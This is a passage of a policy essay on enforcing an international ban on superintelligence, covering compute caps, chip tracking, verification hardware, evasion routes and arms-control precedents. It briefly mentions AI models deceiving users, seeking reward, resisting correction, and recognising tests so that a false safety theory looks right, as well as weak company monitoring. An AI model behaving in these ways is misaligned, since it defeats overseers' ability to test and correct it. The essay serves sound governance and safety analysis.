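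AI researchers were far from a consensus on safety in the 2023 survey. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how Grace and her colleagues phrased the question, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A majority also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Hinton is therefore right that there is no consensus on safety, but the survey also found no consensus that AI would lead to disaster.

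Secrecy is another obstacle. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report, METR came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. A panel that relied on published research, as the IPCC does, would have been too optimistic. To avoid this, a panel would need access to the companies' records and the right to publish enough of them for other scientists to check its reasoning.

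### Whether anyone could know before building it

Scientists have sometimes agreed that a new experiment was safe before anyone ran it. Before the Large Hadron Collider began work in 2008, some people feared its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists could reply that cosmic rays had been striking the planet with more energy for billions of years. During the Manhattan Project, physicists calculated that an atomic bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. They had no natural precedent as good as cosmic rays, and nobody had measured the key reaction, between two nitrogen nuclei. So they assumed it would happen very readily, and found that the air would still lose heat faster than the reaction produced it.

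Superintelligence has no natural precedent either, so a consensus reached in advance would need a theory of how such systems behave. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* is an early attempt at part of such a theory. Researchers could test the theory on systems well short of superintelligence. Before a company trained its next model, researchers would publish predictions of how often it would deceive its users, seek reward or resist correction, and evaluators would then check those predictions. If the predictions were right for several generations of models, including some much more capable than their predecessors, many scientists might begin to trust the theory.

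This only partly answers Dean Ball's objection that nobody could prove a superintelligence safe without building one. The theory would still have to hold for a system more capable than any researchers had tested it on, and a system good at recognising tests could make a false theory look right. The method also requires companies to keep building more capable models for a while. Amodei's slowdown would allow that, but the Sanders-Casar bill would not, at least during its pause.

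## Whether a ban could be enforced across borders

A ban in Britain or the United States would not bind developers elsewhere, so campaigners want a treaty, and the Sobel bill would oblige ministers to seek one. Governments are unlikely to sign unless they can verify that the others are complying. With today's methods they could probably police the largest training projects. Smaller ones are much harder to find, and every year developers need less compute to produce a model of a given ability.

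### A draft treaty

One of the most detailed plans is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They present their draft as one way to carry out the prohibition that the signatories of the 2025 Statement want. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and sit on its governing council. The agreement would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, which inspectors would monitor. People could keep using existing models.

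The halt could last decades. Governments might lift it once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods worked.

A cap of 10²⁴ is very low. OpenAI used roughly 20 times that much compute to train GPT-4, and DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about four times the cap. Scher and his colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Others who want the same ban would set the cap up to a thousand times higher. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight plans, four of which set a cap. Two shared the highest cap, 10²⁷, one by ControlAI's Andrea Miotti and his colleagues and the other by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs at probably above 10²⁶, so a cap of 10²⁷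 would have left companies some room to grow when Miotti and Aguirre proposed it in 2025.

### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to count. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies supply the special memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip and track it to a registered data centre. The inspectors would need the same access to China's own chipmakers.

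Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to identify the owners of most of the rest, but to leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Under the MIRI draft, owners would have to move their chips to monitored sites, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s anywhere else. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large cloud companies could start reporting quickly because they already record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. Such reports wouldn't cover companies or armies that run their own machines.

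To enforce a ban, governments would have to look for undeclared data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program found every data centre above that capacity in satellite images but missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

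A rough calculation (not theirs) shows why the level of the cap matters so much. It assumes that each chip performs a thousand trillion operations a second nonstop, so real projects would take longer.

| Hidden chips | Chance of finding them from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Good, unless the owner disguises the site | 28 hours | 116 days |
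| 1,000 | Poor | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Almost none | 116 days | 32 years |

A cap of 10²⁶ operations is fairly practical to enforce, because anyone breaking it would need either a large site or a long time. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ is much safer if everyone obeys it, but someone with 1,000 hidden chips could break it in less than two weeks. Someone using only the 16 chips that anyone may keep would need about two years to break it.

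### Checking what the chips are doing

Even if inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to tell whether a data centre is running an old model or training a new one. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 possible methods by how close they are to working. Many are better suited to a national regulator than to a treaty between rivals.

| Method | What inspectors could learn | Readiness |
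|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Whether a large site is running, but not what it is doing | Usable now |
| Software that recognises training from a provider's records | Whether customers are training models | Usable now if the provider cooperates |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Needs engineering work |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering work |
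| Meters built into chips | How much compute a project used | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Whether a developer trained a model as declared | Needs research |
| Joint approval by several governments, enforced by the chips | Whether every government agreed to a training run | An idea without a prototype |

The software in the third row identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. Meters built into chips could take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature.

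Until better tools exist, inspectors would have to monitor sites in person. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of data centre gates highly, so that nobody can carry chips in or out unseen. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar monitoring at missile factories under START, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

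Researchers are also working on ways to check a data centre without reading its owner's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a device that would record a digital fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving. The owner would later have to show that the declared work matched those fingerprints. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports laboratory measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia chip draws, which varies with the chip's work. Neither method would find chips in an undeclared building.

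Euronews (2026) reported that the AI company staff who signed July's open letter on pacing asked for an international effort to develop the tools for it. They probably did not think the tools were ready.

These methods partly answer Hinton's objection that no country would let inspectors into its servers, because an inspector who sees only fingerprints learns much less than one who can read the files. But Scher and colleagues accept that verification could still leak sensitive information, and armies will be particularly reluctant to allow it. If rivals couldn't trust any of the monitoring, they could switch off the chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that they were off. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls this a last resort, since it would also end the useful work the chips were doing.

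### Whistleblowers and penalties

Satellites and meters will be unable to detect some violations, so a treaty would also depend on monitoring researchers and hearing from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Governments could interview them regularly, and would probably notice if several dozen of the best known stopped publishing and moved to a military town. Five of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include whistleblower protections.

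Protecting people who report violations from dismissal does little if the government responsible for protecting them is running the secret project. An engineer in that position would need somewhere else to go, so a treaty should probably also offer asylum and money.

Countries that refused to join would first lose access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Sanctions and visa bans could follow. Members might eventually disrupt a project by other means, which Barnett says could include military force. Losing access to chips would be a serious penalty for most countries, because so few companies make them. It would threaten the United States or China much less, and attacking a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. The penalties therefore make sense only if both countries are already members.

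### What three years would do to a fixed cap

The largest technical weakness in all these plans is that a fixed cap becomes outdated, as LawAI warned about compute thresholds in general. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *f* each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* operations allows what would take

*C* × *f*^*t*

operations today. If the factor is 3, a cap of 10²⁶ allows after three years what now takes 2.7 × 10²⁷.

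The MIRI draft uses a figure of 3, from a 2024 study, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about the same number from the falling price of running open models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a higher central estimate of 6, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* goes up to 60. The best current estimate is probably Anson Ho's in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, because he reviewed the earlier ones and tried to include all stages of training. He puts the factor at about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

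| Yearly factor | What a cap of 10²⁶ would allow after three years, in today's terms | Cap needed by then to allow no more than today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| **10** | **10²⁹** | **10²³** |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 8 × 10²⁰ |

With Ho's factor, the cap would allow projects that now take up to 10²⁹ operations, 37 times as many as with a factor of 3. A project that needs 10,000 chips today would need ten, fewer than the 16 anyone could keep at home under the MIRI draft.

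There is some reason to hope that a treaty would slow algorithmic progress. All the estimates come from years when companies were using more and more compute, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the biggest improvements save more in large projects than in small ones. In one comparison Epoch AI describes, switching from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, which today's language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 in a tiny project and 26 in one 30 times larger. If companies could not make their projects bigger, they might not get the larger savings. However, the experiments were very small, and Ho thinks that much of the progress comes from better data, which a cap on compute wouldn't prevent. A negotiator would be unwise to count on a factor much below 10.

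Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as compute. They admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think a cap on compute alone would fail because a single discovery can equal years of gradual progress. The transformer, for example, equaled about two years. They would ban only research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade the treaty, not work on things like self-driving cars.

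Research is harder to police than chips because a new algorithm can begin as a few lines in a notebook. It would be harder still if AI did the research, since interviewing human scientists would then reveal much less. OpenAI's agents already do part of the company's research, so a treaty that depends on monitoring scientists may need to take effect soon to work.

### Smuggled chips, copied models and secret projects

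Smugglers leave few of the sales records that investigators use to find chips. Investigators could instead check a chip's location remotely. Trusted computers in several places would send the chip a coded question and time the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such computers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. But this works only on chips with suitable software, which the owner of a smuggled chip could choose not to install.

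A government could try to evade a ban by hiding a data centre on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that nobody had seriously investigated how easily other countries could detect one, or whether it could be big enough to train a frontier model. The government would still have to obtain the chips, and inspectors would have the best chance of catching it at that stage.

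Downloadable models are a worse problem. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone can then run it on a few. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a company has published a dangerous model, governments can't recall it, even by treaty. Even if the company kept the model to itself, it couldn't prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore argues that governments must act before anyone trains such a model, because afterwards they would have to monitor every small group of chips that could run it.

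Existing models also help people train new ones with less compute. A small model can learn from a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, the small model kept 97% of the larger one's abilities with 3% of the compute. To limit this, the MIRI draft sets a separate cap of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models.

A secret state project would combine all these difficulties, since a government can order its own customs officers and power companies to keep quiet. Other countries would need to discover the project before it finished. Suppose, for illustration, that their intelligence agencies had a 20% chance of finding it in any month. They would have a 93% chance of finding it within a year. The chance would be nearly 60% if the project took 116 days, as in the example of 10,000 chips and 10²⁶ operations, and about 8% if better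 methods then cut the time to 12 days. The agencies could also search during the months of construction beforehand, so the real odds might be better, but they would still get worse each year.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Campaigners usually compare a ban on superintelligence with nuclear arms control. The comparison holds best for large data centres, because the advanced chips they need, like enriched uranium, are scarce, hard to make and possible to count. START is also good evidence that two governments that deeply distrust each other can accept intrusive inspections when they are frightened enough.

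The comparison with nuclear weapons holds less well for finished models, because a model can be copied onto a portable drive. Nuclear agreements have also failed several times without causing a global catastrophe. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006. If Hinton is right about loss of control, a single failure of a superintelligence ban could cause such a catastrophe. Des Browne writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that a nuclear weapon can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off.

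In 2025, Hinton objected that AI has too many good uses for anyone to give it up. That is a strong objection to a treaty against AI in general, but a weaker one to a treaty that lets people keep using existing models, although they would have to give up better ones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a closer precedent for regulating an industry with so many legitimate uses. Its inspectors visit factories that make products such as pesticides, under rules that protect trade secrets. A member can also request a short-notice inspection of another member's site. By 2023, members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, so inspections of what a country declares can succeed while the country hides the rest.

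The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the discouraging precedent. It has no inspectorate, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built up a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. A weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, just as a small group of chips training a forbidden model looks like any other small group of chips. An AI treaty signed now could work somewhat like the nuclear agreements, but it would come to resemble the biological one if the compute needed for dangerous models keeps falling.

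Ansari argues that AI inspectors should aim for the standard used for nuclear material, under which tampering leaves evidence, rather than for equipment that nobody can tamper with. This is sensible as engineering, but it is enough only if other countries have time to respond after they find the evidence.

### What China and the United States have agreed

In his September essay, Amodei wanted China's cooperation on a slowdown, but he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centres. China objected to the essay as a product of Cold War thinking, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic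 CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

Guo also said that all parties should work together on AI, and the head of China's security ministry had recently called for faster progress on managing AI's security risks. Beijing seems to object more to the chip restrictions than to talks about safety. The two will be hard to separate in a treaty, because a system that shows inspectors where every chip is would also help the United States keep chips out of China. The MIRI draft would give China a seat on the governing council from the start, and it accepts that the United States would give up its lead. Amodei is asking much more of China, because he wants the United States to keep that lead.

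Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) presents the result as an agreement, while *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes a dialogue in which officials would discuss how each country might notify the other of incidents. Both accounts can be right if the leaders approved the idea and left the details for later. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

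Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. In public, Trump has rejected global AI regulation, while Xi has called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). After the meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement covers only military use, so it would not restrict what companies build even if both countries kept to it.

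A channel for reporting incidents is still worth having. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles in 1972. Hinton thinks governments have a year or two to set limits on AI, so they would have to move much faster than the two superpowers did.

### Britain's G20 presidency and the scientists' letter

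The parliamentarians who support Sobel's bill want Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a good place to start discussions. But its declarations aren't binding, and its members decide by consensus, so Trump could block even a mild one. Taiwan, where TSMC makes its most advanced chips, isn't a member.

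Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states that agree to prohibit it everywhere. Britain alone has little leverage over the leading companies. Until October, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving the AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). A coalition with the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would be stronger, because those countries supply essential parts of the chip industry. But they would have to be willing to use that leverage against the United States, which protects South Korea and Japan under bilateral defense treaties and the Netherlands through NATO.

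On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, made a more modest request for an international body that would set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would also keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually be public. Developers would at first have to keep such models off outside networks, under independent oversight. The signatories said voluntary promises were not enough and asked companies to adopt strict standards immediately, while governments worked on a formal system.

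Their letter deals with failures like those of the summer of 2026 and does not call for a ban. A government could accept it without believing in superintelligence. Yann LeCun, who blames those failures on poor engineering, did not sign, although his diagnosis would seem to require better containment. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that existing European law was enough to deal with rogue AI.

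Hinton doesn't expect containment to work on a superintelligence, so for him the letter can only be a partial answer. But a body that inspected test environments and investigated incidents in many countries would gain experience that inspectors under a later treaty would need.

### Whether the race argument defeats a ban

Supporters of a treaty largely accept the race argument against a ban in one country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimated that if the United States and China both stopped but did not try to restrain anyone else, they would gain perhaps a couple of years. Chinese developers might take longer than six months without American models to learn from, but a permanent American ban would still leave others to decide whether to build superintelligence.

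An agreement between both countries is different. A government deciding whether to cheat has to consider how likely it is to keep control of what it builds. Let *c* be that probability, *V* the value of winning and *D* the loss in a catastrophe. If the other side is keeping the treaty, cheating is worthwhile only if

*c* × *V* > (1 − *c*) × *D*

If a government thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, it should cheat on a ban only if it is more than 90% sure of keeping control of the superintelligence. This calculation is simplified and does not come from any of the treaty plans.

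If the government believes its rival is cheating, staying out of the race no longer prevents a catastrophe, because the rival may cause one anyway. Staying out also gives up any chance of winning. A government that was only 50% sure of keeping control could then decide to race, even though it would have honored a treaty it trusted. It might still hold back if it thought two hurried projects were much more dangerous than one.

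The race argument therefore rules out a permanent ban by one side, but for a treaty it is a reason to include verification. Inspections can be imperfect as long as each government believes the other is probably keeping its word. A government that seriously fears losing control of a superintelligence needs less reassurance than one that expects to win the race, so better evidence about whether anyone could control one might help a treaty as much as better satellites would.

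Legislators could reduce the risk of stopping alone by passing a ban that takes effect only when other countries pass one too. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force after 65 countries had ratified it, but the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 specific countries. The United States and China are among those that have not ratified it, and the treaty is still not in force 30 years later. A ban on superintelligence that waited for both of them could also fail to take effect.

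Governments that can't agree on a ban could still take some of the preparatory steps Barnett recommends, such as tracking chips, funding research on monitoring and sharing information about large data centres. These steps would cost far less than stopping development and would help with a slowdown as well as a ban. He thinks they are urgent because some changes, such as the release of a dangerous model, would be almost impossible to reverse, and nobody knows how to tell in advance when it will be too late.
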